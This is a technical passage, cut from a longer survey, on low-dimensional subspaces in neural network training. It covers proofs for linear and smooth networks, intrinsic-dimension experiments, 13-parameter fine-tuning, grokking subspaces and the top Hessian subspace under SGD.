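at every step t. The columns of U₁, U₂, V₁ and V₂ are directions that never change. M(t) is a 2K by 2K matrix that holds everything the layer learns, and ρ(t) is a single number that stays at ε unless weight decay shrinks it. A similar result holds for a network with as many outputs as inputs if YXᵀ, which records how the outputs correlate with the inputs, has a low rank r. The learning subspace then has 2r dimensions.

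As Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, the proof first finds the directions in which no learning occurs, then defines the learning subspace as their orthogonal complement. Let G be the first gradient of W₁, with rank at most K, and let v be an input direction that W₁ initially maps to εu. If Gv = 0, the first step does not change where W₁ sends v. If also Gᵀu = 0, the step does not send any other input towards u. Each equation puts at most K constraints on v, so at least d − 2K independent directions satisfy both. The next layer's gradient is zero on u, and the argument repeats for every layer and every later step.

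*Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers three 1,000 by 1,000 matrices whose product must match a target of rank 5. Training only 300 numbers is enough, instead of all three million. For ε = 0.001, the error bound guarantees that the squared distance between the small network's overall matrix and the large one's stays below about 10⁻¹⁵ throughout training.

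The theorem confines only the change in the weights. The term ρ(t)U₂V₂ᵀ preserves most of the random initialization, so W(t) is close to low rank only if ε is small or weight decay has removed that term.

The weights are only approximately confined when a condition of the proofs fails. Yaras and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix from 20 per cent of its entries. Training ignored errors on the missing entries, which masks them much as ReLU masks its inputs. A compressed network with frozen outer directions drifted away from the full network late in training and ended with a fairly high error. Training those directions at a hundredth of the normal learning rate largely removed the problem.

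The construction also implies that two runs with different random starts would share half of the first layer's 2K input directions, where K is the number of outputs. These directions are spanned by the K rows of YXᵀ, which the data determine, and the K rows of the untrained network's overall matrix, which are random. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, 10 of the 20 principal angles between the two runs' subspaces would be 0 and most of the others would be large. If ε is small, training has little to remove along the random directions, so nearly all of the first layer's change lies along the shared ones. The hidden layers' subspaces would not agree in this way, because each run's random starting matrices rotate them differently.

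### Approximate confinement with smooth activations

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to nonlinear networks. Its theorem covers activation functions whose slope changes gradually, such as GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in language models.

Smoothness matters because it keeps the mask nearly constant when the starting weights are small. All pre-activations are then close to zero, where a smooth function has a nearly constant slope, so the gradient is close to a multiple of W₂ᵀEXᵀ, which has rank at most K. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its mask is a mixture of zeros and ones however small the weights are. Xu and colleagues checked this by shrinking the starting weights. The gradient's singular values beyond the first K shrank in proportion with GELU, but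 with ReLU they did not shrink and were of a similar order to the first K.

The theorem is for two-layer networks with a fixed second layer. It keeps the whitened inputs, the small number of outputs, the squared error and full-batch gradient descent of the linear case, and W₁ must start with columns of a small length ε at right angles to one another. Xu and colleagues use the initial weights and the first gradient to choose fixed axes in which W₁ splits into four blocks. One block takes in 2K input directions and plays the part of M(t). In the linear theorem the rest of the matrix learns nothing, but here each of the other three blocks can change at every step by up to a constant times

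η√(σ₁²A² + (d − 2K)σ²_{K+1}).

Here η is the step size, and σ₁ and σ_{K+1} are the largest and the (K+1)th singular values of the current gradient. The quantity A measures how far the gradient's top K directions have turned since the start. If the gradient had rank K and these directions never turned, the expression would be zero. The theorem does not establish that the expression stays small.

A corollary bounds the leakage over time, but it assumes that the gradient shrinks geometrically and that the gradient's (K+1)th singular value stays clearly below the Kth singular value of W₂ᵀYXᵀ, which is fixed. Xu and colleagues observed both in simulations but say they have not proved them. Even under these assumptions, the per-step bounds add up to a total that does not approach zero as the step size shrinks, so the evidence that the leakage is minor comes from experiments.

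Those experiments support the claim for small networks. In a network with 64 inputs, 72 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, the main block has only 128 of the first layer's 4,608 entries, yet it accounted for almost all of the squared change in the weights. Training the second layer as well made little difference. The main block also accounted for most of the change in four-layer networks with unwhitened data and a standard classification loss. Its share was smaller under the training algorithms Adam and Muon than under ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

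Xu and colleagues also built networks that had only the small blocks and trainable outer matrices. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, a version 20 dimensions wide nearly matched the full 784-wide network when the outer matrices started in the predicted subspaces, but did noticeably worse when they started in random ones. In VGG-16, a larger image network, a small version of the final layers nearly matched the full version when the whole network was trained, but fell 5 to 10 percentage points short when the earlier layers were frozen. The study does not cover attention.

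An older theorem comes closer to showing that runs share a subspace. For Gaussian inputs and a target that depends only on a few linear combinations of them, *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) proves that stochastic gradient descent with strong weight decay brings the first-layer weights of a two-layer network into the subspace of those combinations. The task alone defines this subspace, so every successful run must converge to it. Weight decay is essential because it removes the remnants of the random initialization. Without it, the neurons in the paper's experiments did not converge to the subspace.

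### Estimating a shared subspace from many tasks

Kaushik and colleagues, whose survey reports that many networks of the same design share a subspace, added two conditional theorems in the October 2026 version of their paper. One is about estimation. Suppose each task has an ideal predictor, and treat the predictors as vectors in a space of functions. The best k-dimensional subspace for the whole population of tasks consists of the top k eigenvectors of the average of f ⊗ f, the function-space version of the matrix ffᵀ. An analyst has only T tasks and an imperfect predictor for each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated subspace and the true one is at most

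(2/γ)(3B²√(ln(2/δ)/T) + 2Bη₁ + η₂).

The distance is the sine of the largest principal angle, and B is the largest size an ideal predictor can have. The learned predictors have mean error η₁ and mean squared error η₂. The eigengap γ is the difference between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. If γ is small, a small error can replace a direction inside the subspace with one outside it. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the first term but leaves the other two unchanged.

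The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of tasks. The eigenvalues add up to at most B², so the 16th largest, and hence the eigengap for k = 16, is at most B²/16. Even with perfect predictors and 95 per cent confidence, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, until there are about 34,000 tasks, whereas the survey's largest collections have about 500 models. Estimation may work far better than the bound guarantees.

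The theorem also does not show that a small subspace captures most of the variation. Any collection of tasks with an eigengap has a top-16 subspace, even if most of the variation lies outside it. Kaushik and colleagues say explicitly that the result concerns only estimation.

Because the theorem is about functions and the survey is about weights, they also prove a correspondence between the two. It applies to models that share starting weights θ₀ and stay in the range where the output is a linear function of the weight change:

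f_θ(x) = f_θ₀(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The vector g(x) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. Every gradient step is a combination of such vectors, so without weight decay the weight changes stay in the subspace these vectors span. If we measure the distance between two functions by the distance between the weight changes in this subspace that produce them, principal component analysis gives the same eigenvalues and matching directions for the weights and the functions.

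Kaushik and colleagues list three ways their survey differs from this setting. It analyses the rows or columns of the weight matrices separately instead of treating each model as one vector, it subtracts a different kind of average, and it includes models trained from scratch, which have no common θ₀. Fine-tuning that moves the weights far from θ₀ would also take them outside the linear range.

### When two runs would have to agree

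The other theorem is about two networks of the same design, trained on separate samples from one distribution. Its main assumption is that training makes each layer's dominant weight subspace equal to the top k eigenvectors of the covariance of that layer's inputs. The first layers then agree almost automatically, since both networks receive the same kind of data. If sampling error changes the covariance by at most e₁, and its eigengap is at least γ₁, the two subspaces are at most 4e₁/γ₁ apart. For a later layer l, the bound is

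d_l ≤ (2/γ_l)(2e_l + S_l d_{l−1}),

where d_l is the distance between the two networks' subspaces at that layer. The constant S_l limits how much a difference in one layer's subspace can change the covariance of the next layer's inputs. With unlimited data the sampling errors vanish, and so do the distances at every layer.

The argument depends on the assumption about covariance, which fails in simple cases. Suppose a linear model has two uncorrelated inputs, one with variance 100 that is unrelated to the target and one with variance 1 that equals the target. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes only the second weight, although the top eigenvector of the covariance points along the first input. In the theorem for deep linear networks, the whitened inputs have the same variance in every direction, and the subspace depends on the targets and the random initialization.

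Beyond the first layer, the theorem also applies only if the neurons are already in matching order, because of the constant S_l. Two networks that differ only in the order of their first-layer neurons have d₁ = 0, but their second-layer inputs generally have different covariances, so no finite S₂ works.

Kaushik and colleagues call the covariance assumption an open problem for nonlinear networks in general and state that their analysis does not prove universality for the networks they study. No theorem described here proves that ordinary networks share a weight subspace, so the claim depends on measurements.

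## Experiments that restrict training to a chosen subspace

When no proof is available, an experimenter can restrict training to a chosen subspace. If the network still learns, the subspace contains good weights. To find out whether the subspace is special, the experimenter must compare it with others of the same dimension.

### Random subspaces and intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the standard version of the experiment. They draw random initial weights θ₀ for a network with D weights, and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns of unit length. Both then stay fixed. Training adjusts only a list z of d numbers, and the network's weights are

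θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Since z starts at zero, training begins at the ordinary initial weights, but it can move them along only d directions. Li and colleagues increase d until performance reaches 90 per cent of what training all the weights achieves, and they call this value of d the intrinsic dimension.

They illustrate the idea with a problem whose answer is known. There are 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10, and the loss is the squared error in these sums. Ten linear equations in 1,000 unknowns leave a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions. Let A be the 10 by 1,000 matrix that adds up each group, and let b list the ten targets. Inside the random subspace, the equations become

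APz = b − Aθ₀,

which is ten equations in d unknowns. For a random P they almost certainly have a solution if d is 10 or more, and almost certainly have none if d is 9 or less. When Li and colleagues ran the training, solutions first appeared at d = 10. The intrinsic dimension here is the number of constraints, 1,000 − 990.

Real tasks do not come with a list of constraints, and no sharp line separates solutions from failures. Li and colleagues first tried to require performance statistically indistinguishable from full training, but the resulting dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as D. The 90 per cent rule gave steadier results. Their measurements on image classification are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were tiny by current standards:

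| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional (LeNet) | 44,426 | 290 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional (LeNet) | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | Convolutional (SqueezeNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |
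| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for an accuracy of only about 50 per cent. The last row, which uses accuracy on the training images, shows that intrinsic dimension is not always low. Memorising 50,000 random labels took 3.8 trainable numbers per label. Intrinsic dimension also depends on how well the network suits the data. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, but the convolutional network, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, needed 1,400 instead of 290.

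Across 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension on MNIST varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions.

Restricting training to a subspace can still slow it down. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network with 480 weights to solve a simple differential equation. Training along ten random directions reached the same final loss as training all 480 weights, but took longer.

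### What success in a random subspace implies

In the MNIST sweep, Li and colleagues ran each setting three times and found that the quality of the solution depended heavily on d and little on the choice of P. This suggests that almost every subspace of sufficient size works, which would mean that the set of solutions is large and no particular subspace stands out. A subspace that works would tell us where the solutions are only if such subspaces were rare. The results therefore don't show that trained networks lie in one particular subspace of 750 dimensions.

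In three dimensions, a random line almost never meets another line but almost always meets a plane. In D dimensions, a flat set of s dimensions and a random flat subspace of d dimensions generally meet when s + d is at least D. By this count, the good weights for the fully connected MNIST network form a set of about 199,210 − 750 = 198,460 dimensions.

Real solution sets are curved, and the 90 per cent rule makes them thick as well, since a good network stays good after any sufficiently small change. A rough calculation shows that they must nevertheless be very extended. Suppose the good weights formed a ball of radius ρ around a single point at distance R from θ₀. A random subspace captures on average a fraction d/D of the squared distance to that point, so it typically gets no closer to the point than

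R√(1 − d/D).

For 750 directions out of 199,210, the distance from the subspace to the centre of a ball of good weights is 99.8 per cent of R, the distance from the untrained weights to that centre. The subspace would miss the ball unless the ball reached almost all the way back to the untrained weights. The good weights must instead stretch a long way in most directions.

Two successful runs also change the weights in almost perpendicular directions, though both learn to recognise digits. Two random 750-dimensional subspaces of a 199,210-dimensional space have a mean squared cosine of about 0.004, which corresponds to a typical angle of 86 degrees. The intrinsic dimension does not measure how many directions unrestricted training uses.

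An experiment can single out a subspace only if training succeeds along the chosen directions but fails along the same number of random ones. The chosen directions might come from the task, the curvature of the loss, or other trained models.

### Fine-tuning from a pretrained start

Pretrained language models can be fine-tuned along very few random directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the random θ₀ with the weights of a pretrained model and otherwise followed the same procedure. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, storing an ordinary random matrix P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random matrix that a computer can apply without storing it in full. They also used a few of the d trainable numbers as scale factors, one per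 layer, so that training could concentrate the change in the layers where it helped most.

RoBERTa-Large then needed 207 trainable numbers to reach 90 per cent of full performance on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on QQP, a larger test that asks the same of two questions. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. Without the scale factors, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 on MRPC and the same 774 on QQP.

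The 90 per cent rule is lenient for tasks with two possible answers, because guessing can already be right half the time. If full fine-tuning reaches 90 per cent accuracy, the threshold is 81 per cent, which requires only 31 of the 40 points that full fine-tuning gains over an even guess.

Pretraining seems to cause much of the reduction. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks at regular intervals. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining, which used no data from those tasks. Across published models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but their training also differed.

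The directions were still random, so the conclusion about location is the same as for MNIST. In the ball calculation, a random subspace hits the good region more easily if that region is wide compared with its distance from the starting point. Given the low numbers, pretraining apparently brings the weights to a starting point where this is true for many tasks.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the count much lower, but with directions that are only partly random. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. TinyLoRA takes the r strongest pieces, with the output directions as the columns of U, the input directions as the columns of V and the strengths on the diagonal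 of Σ. It then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The r × r matrices P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. If r and u are both 1, P₁ is a single number p, and the update just multiplies the strength of the strongest piece by 1 + v₁p. For r = 2, the value in the main experiments, the update also mixes the two strongest pieces.

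The pretrained weights therefore largely determine where the update can go. The main test model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers, and TinyLoRA adapts seven matrices in each, for a total of 196. Each matrix has a 2 by 2 core with four entries, so every update lies in a 784-dimensional space within a weight space of 7.6 billion dimensions. TinyLoRA picks random directions within this smaller space. A separately pretrained model would have different singular vectors, so its updates would lie in a different space.

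In their ablations, Morris and colleagues found that raising r from 1 to 2 helped a little and that larger values made results worse. They did not try replacing the singular vectors with random directions, so they did not test whether the singular vectors are essential.

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict a given solution token by token. In reinforcement learning, for which they used an algorithm called GRPO, the model writes four solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. The best learning rate changes with the number of trainable parameters, so they tried seven rates between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each number and reported the best result,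 averaged over three random seeds.

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B started at 76 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91 per cent by training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95 per cent by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83 and 84 per cent. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning added about four points. Each result is the best from seven learning rates, which raises the scores slightly but is unlikely to explain the 15-point gain with 13 parameters or the 8-point gap between the methods at that size.

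Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the gap comes from how much information the model has to absorb under each method. Marking four solutions to a problem right or wrong provides at most four bits of useful information. A written solution also contains wording choices unrelated to correctness, and supervised training has to fit those too. They note that supervised training might behave differently on solutions the model wrote itself.

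### How large the gain is

Another table in the same paper gives a different starting point. It lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training and at 91.8 per cent after 13 parameters were trained, this time on MATH, a collection of harder problems. The gain here is 3.6 points instead of 15.

The table compares an adapted instruction-tuned model with an untrained base model, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of the 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues copied the untrained row and the row for full fine-tuning from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where 88.2 is the score of the base Qwen2.5-7B, before any instruction tuning.

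The harder tests have the same problem. On MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the table shows a rise from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent with 13 parameters. But the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of 75.5 per cent on MATH for the instruction-tuned model without further training. The test sets and prompts differ, so the two scores can't simply be subtracted, but it remains unclear whether the 13 parameters helped at all. The claim that 196 parameters keep 87 per cent of the benefit of full fine-tuning depends on the same borrowed row, since it compares a rise from 40.3 to 53.2 with one from 40.3 to 55.2.

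The rise from 76 to 91 per cent does not have this defect, because Morris and colleagues measured both scores themselves, but its meaning is less clear. If the base model can score 88.2 per cent under other conditions, the instruction-tuned model at 76 per cent was probably losing some points for reasons other than mathematics, such as the format of its answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, and that training changes only its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

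Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

In a larger follow-up, *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) supported the basic finding with 2,098 training runs on ten models from four families. With so few parameters, they could search for good values without gradients. They tested candidate values, fitted a statistical model to the scores, and used it to pick the next candidates. With at most four trainable parameters, this search matched or exceeded the gains from GRPO. The differences were largest on Qwen models, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K for the base Qwen2.5-7B with two parameters. Each seed had its own random matrices, so the gains probably don't depend on one lucky draw.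 Random directions within the space defined by the singular vectors again seem to be good enough.

Researchers have begun to use TinyLoRA for other purposes. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses it to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the small number of parameters to derive guarantees about performance on new problems, since an update that fits in a few bytes can store little of the training set.

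### Intrinsic dimension and the form of the training data

The number of parameters a model needs depends on how the task is presented in the training data. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Gemma-3 models on the GSM8K problems with solutions in 14 styles. Some solutions gave just the answer, some explained the steps at various lengths, and some were short programs that a computer then ran. For each style, they looked for the smallest LoRA adapter that reached the same training accuracy, which was 63 per cent for the model with 4 billion weights.

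The program style needed 1.5 million parameters and gave the best overall accuracy on test problems, 46 per cent, while bare answers needed 5.2 billion and gave 7 per cent. Across all 14 styles, the rank correlation between a low parameter count and high test accuracy was 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller one, which has 1 billion weights. Length alone predicted the count poorly. For the larger model, explanations of one or two sentences needed 3.9 million parameters, unrestricted ones more than twice as long needed only 2.1 million, and a still longer style built around critical thinking needed 104 million. Wrong answers had a much larger effect than length. When half of the short explanations ended in a wrong answer, their count rose to 2.7 billion.

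These counts are numbers of trainable parameters, not dimensions in the sense of Li and colleagues. Training chooses both factors of a LoRA adapter, so the directions are not fixed in advance. The updates of a given rank also do not form a flat subspace, since the sum of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The count can exceed the size of the model, as the 5.2 billion does, because full-rank LoRA stores two large matrices for every one it adapts. The finding concerns how much capacity a style of solution requires and does not locate the solution in weight space.

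### A subspace computed before training

For one kind of task, researchers have found directions that work where random ones fail. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, gets new ones right. In the main task, the network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must predict the result of doing one after the other. It trains on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs.

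Each rearrangement enters the network as a list of 120 numbers with a single 1, so the input space has 120 dimensions. Jeong and colleagues look for a subspace of this space that the task itself singles out. Composing every input with a fixed rearrangement permutes the labels but leaves the structure of the task as it was, so the subspace should not change under such relabelling. They prove that only combinations of certain blocks satisfy this condition. For a block that belongs to a set of n by n matrices representing the rearrangements, the projection onto the block is

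P = (n/120) Σ χ(g)L_g.

The sum runs over all 120 rearrangements g. The matrix L_g relabels the inputs by composing them with g, and χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the n by n matrix for g. All of this can be computed from the multiplication table, without any training. The block has n² dimensions, and the dimensions of the seven blocks are 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36, which add up to 120.

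A useful block must also distinguish all 120 rearrangements. The two one-dimensional blocks don't, because one is constant and the other depends only on whether a rearrangement is even or odd, which leaves 60 candidates for the answer and limits accuracy to about 1 in 60. The smallest blocks that suffice have 16 dimensions. One amounts to a five-by-five table of where each object goes, with the constant part removed. The other is the same table with its signs reversed for odd rearrangements.

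Jeong and colleagues then projected the inputs and outputs of the network onto one of these 16-dimensional blocks throughout training. The median run passed 95 per cent test accuracy after 150 steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted training, and before it had fitted all its training examples. With 16 random directions instead, the network learned only 14 per cent of the training pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. The inputs were still distinguishable, because a random projection gives each of the 120 rearrangements a different vector.

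They also tested whether starting near the right subspace is enough. They rotated the initial embeddings (the matrices that take in the two inputs) partway towards the computed block, keeping their length fixed, and larger rotations shortened the delay more. The same rotations towards random 16-dimensional subspaces had no such effect. In another test, they paused ordinary runs at step 5,000 and applied a rotation. Runs rotated towards the block reached good test performance 2.4 times sooner, compared with only 1.1 times sooner for an equally large rotation towards a random subspace.

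Unrestricted networks tend to favour the same subspace. In 20 ordinary runs, a median of 90.5 per cent of the squared size of the final embeddings lay in one of the two 16-dimensional blocks, against 13.3 per cent by chance. All 20 runs favoured the same block, but eight ended with only 33 to 57 per cent in it and still solved the task completely. Raising the other block's initial share to 18 per cent was enough to reverse the preference in all five runs.

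This is much better evidence for a shared subspace than a low intrinsic dimension is, but the 16 dimensions are directions among the inputs, not directions in weight space. The inputs have the same meaning for every network, so one can compare runs without matching their neurons. Each embedding matrix has 256 rows, so restricting it to these 16 dimensions still leaves 16 × 256 = 4,096 free coordinates out of 30,720.

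The failure of random directions is also consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose random subspaces fail when they are too small. Jeong and colleagues tested random subspaces of only 16 and 5 dimensions, so it is unknown how many random directions would be enough. Their method requires a task with an exact, known symmetry that acts directly on the inputs, so it does not define a target subspace for ordinary text or photographs.

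## Measurements during training: where gradients point and what stays unchanged

Restricted training cannot show where ordinary training takes the weights, so researchers have also taken measurements during unrestricted runs. Most recorded the gradient's direction. Newer studies measure how much of a small change to the initial weights remains at the end of training.

### The top Hessian subspace

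The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. It describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Its eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. At a minimum of the loss, moving a small distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². In networks that sort inputs into k classes, Sagun and co-authors found about k eigenvalues far larger than the rest, most of which were close to zero. The eigenvectors of the k largest eigenvalues span the top Hessian subspace.

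Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in this subspace. If g is the gradient and g_top is its projection onto the top Hessian subspace, the fraction is

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, but they computed g and H from the whole training set. One of their networks, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, has 89,610 weights and biases. Ten random directions in the space of these parameters would contain about 0.01 per cent of the gradient's squared length on average. The share in the top ten Hessian directions started small and quickly rose to nearly 100 per cent. The same happened in a small convolutional network and in ResNet-18, a larger image network.

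The subspace also changed slowly. From about step 100 onward, the top ten directions overlapped substantially with the top ten much later in training, while the next ten directions soon lost their overlap. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the top Hessian subspace, so only the subspace as a whole was stable.

Finding the eigenvectors of such a large matrix is slow, so for other networks Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine between g and Hg. This cosine is high when g lies mostly in the top Hessian subspace. They estimated that it would be about 0.87 for a random vector in that subspace. They measured values from 0.86 to 0.99, including 0.89 for a network trained with Adam and 0.86 for networks trained on random labels.

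An argument suggests that learning needs only these directions. A small step −ηg, where η is the step size, lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from g_top, the step −ηg_top should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. For the digit classifier, that would mean about ten directions at a time, far fewer than the gradient-rank bound for linear networks allows.

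### Training with and without the top directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the argument directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks with ordinary SGD until the gradient lay mostly in the top Hessian subspace. They then continued training in separate runs, keeping either only the part of each update inside the subspace or only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step to keep it current.

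When Song and colleagues restricted each update to the top Hessian subspace, training stopped reducing the loss and in the long run slowly increased it. The loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training when they instead removed the top directions from each update, even though the removed part made up most of the update. They found this in a fully connected network trained on 5,000 digits, a convolutional network trained on 5,000 photographs and a small transformer trained on 1,000 sentences.

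Song and colleagues made the switch when a running average of the alignment passed 0.95. They calculate alignment as a ratio of lengths rather than squared lengths, so their 0.95 corresponds to an f_top of about 0.90. At that point the convolutional network had a training accuracy of about 53 per cent and the transformer 69 per cent, so both could still improve. Confined training also failed with a different loss function and in two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8.

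### A valley in numbers

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss of two weights,

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

This is a valley, steep across (x) and shallow along its floor (y). The Hessian has eigenvalues 1,000 and 1, so the top Hessian subspace is the x-axis. Suppose training has reached x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, very close to the floor but far from the minimum at (0, 0). The gradient there is (1000x, y) = (10, 0.5), so

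f_top = 10² / (10² + 0.5²) = 0.998.

Yet x accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175, and y for the other 0.125. Moving along x alone cannot bring the loss below 0.125, however well the gradient aligns with x.

As Gur-Ari and colleagues argued, a single exact gradient step lowers the loss mainly through x. With a step size of 0.0001, x goes from 0.01 to 0.009, which lowers the loss by 0.0095, while the movement in y lowers it by only 0.000025. SGD cancels the gain from x because its gradients are noisy. In the example, the training set has two items with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which average to L, and each step uses one of them at random. The x part of the gradient is then 60 or −40 instead of 10, so x moves to 0.004 or 0.014. The x part of the loss becomes 0.008 or 0.098, which average 0.053, slightly more than the initial 0.05.

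Noise therefore keeps x at a typical size of about 0.01 for as long as y stays near 0.5. At every step the gradient points back towards the floor, but the noise undoes the correction. Meanwhile y shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step. After about 6,900 steps, y has halved and its part of the loss has fallen from 0.125 to 0.031.

If this explanation is right, the alignment should disappear when the noise does. In the valley, each exact gradient step shrinks x by a tenth, so after 100 steps f_top falls below one in a million while y has hardly changed. Song and colleagues saw the same effect in the digit network. The alignment dropped to almost 0 when they switched from SGD to gradients computed on the full training set, and jumped to almost 1 when they switched the other way. Larger batches, which give less noisy gradients, also reduced it. SGD and full-batch training followed nearly the same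 path through weight space, although their gradients were almost perpendicular.

The gradient's direction is thus a poor guide to where the weights go. Song and colleagues mention that Tao Li and co-authors trained a ResNet8 inside a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. Li and co-authors found the 15 directions by principal component analysis of the weights at successive points of a training run. In the valley, this method would pick out a direction close to y, while the top Hessian subspace is the x direction. A network can therefore have a low-dimensional training path that has little to do with its top Hessian subspace. Because the 15 directions came from a training path, their success does not show that independently initialised networks would use the same ones.

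### Large steps, momentum and Adam

Large steps can also cause alignment, even without noise. An exact gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature across the valley. If λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps to the opposite wall and lands higher each time. In real networks trained with large steps, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value, a state called the edge of stability. The weights bounce between the walls, so the gradient aligns with the top Hessian subspace. Song and colleagues repeated both projections in this state. Updates inside the subspace again failed to reduce the loss, and updates outside it again did as well as normal ones.

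Less of each update lies in the top Hessian subspace when training uses Adam or momentum, which averages recent gradients. With Adam, the part of the update inside the subspace was between 0.05 and 0.5 times as long as the full update in the digit network. Confining the updates to the subspace still stopped progress.

Song and colleagues also computed an effective step size inside and outside the top Hessian subspace by comparing the actual movement in each part with the gradient there. For plain gradient descent on the transformer, it was 0.01 in both parts. For Adam, it averaged 0.0004 inside the subspace and 2.66 outside it over the first 1,000 steps. In all the settings they tested, training was faster when the effective step outside the subspace was larger.

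Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, calculated for which step sizes the projected updates help or hurt. Their loss is quadratic, like the valley, but has many dimensions. Let c be the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with curvature λ, and κ² the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. Updates confined to a chosen set of eigenvectors reduce the expected loss in one step exactly when

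η < 2Σλ²c² / (Σλ³c² + Σλκ²),

where the sums run over the chosen eigenvectors. In the valley at (0.01, 0.5), the noise has a standard deviation of 50 along x and 1 along y. The limit is then about 0.00008 for updates along x and 0.4 for updates along y. At any step size between the two, including the 0.0001 used above, moving only along x raises the expected loss and moving only along y lowers it. Deng, Liao and colleagues prove that such a range exists for almost any degree of alignment if the gap between the large and small eigenvalues is wide enough.

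They also describe how alignment develops at a constant step size. If the weights start far from the minimum, alignment first falls because the distance to the minimum shrinks quickly along the steep directions. It later rises and settles at a level that depends on noise and curvature. For small steps and equal noise in all directions, this level is approximately the sum of the large eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Ten directions with curvature 1,000 and 10,000 directions with curvature 1 would give one half, so a few steep directions do not guarantee high alignment.

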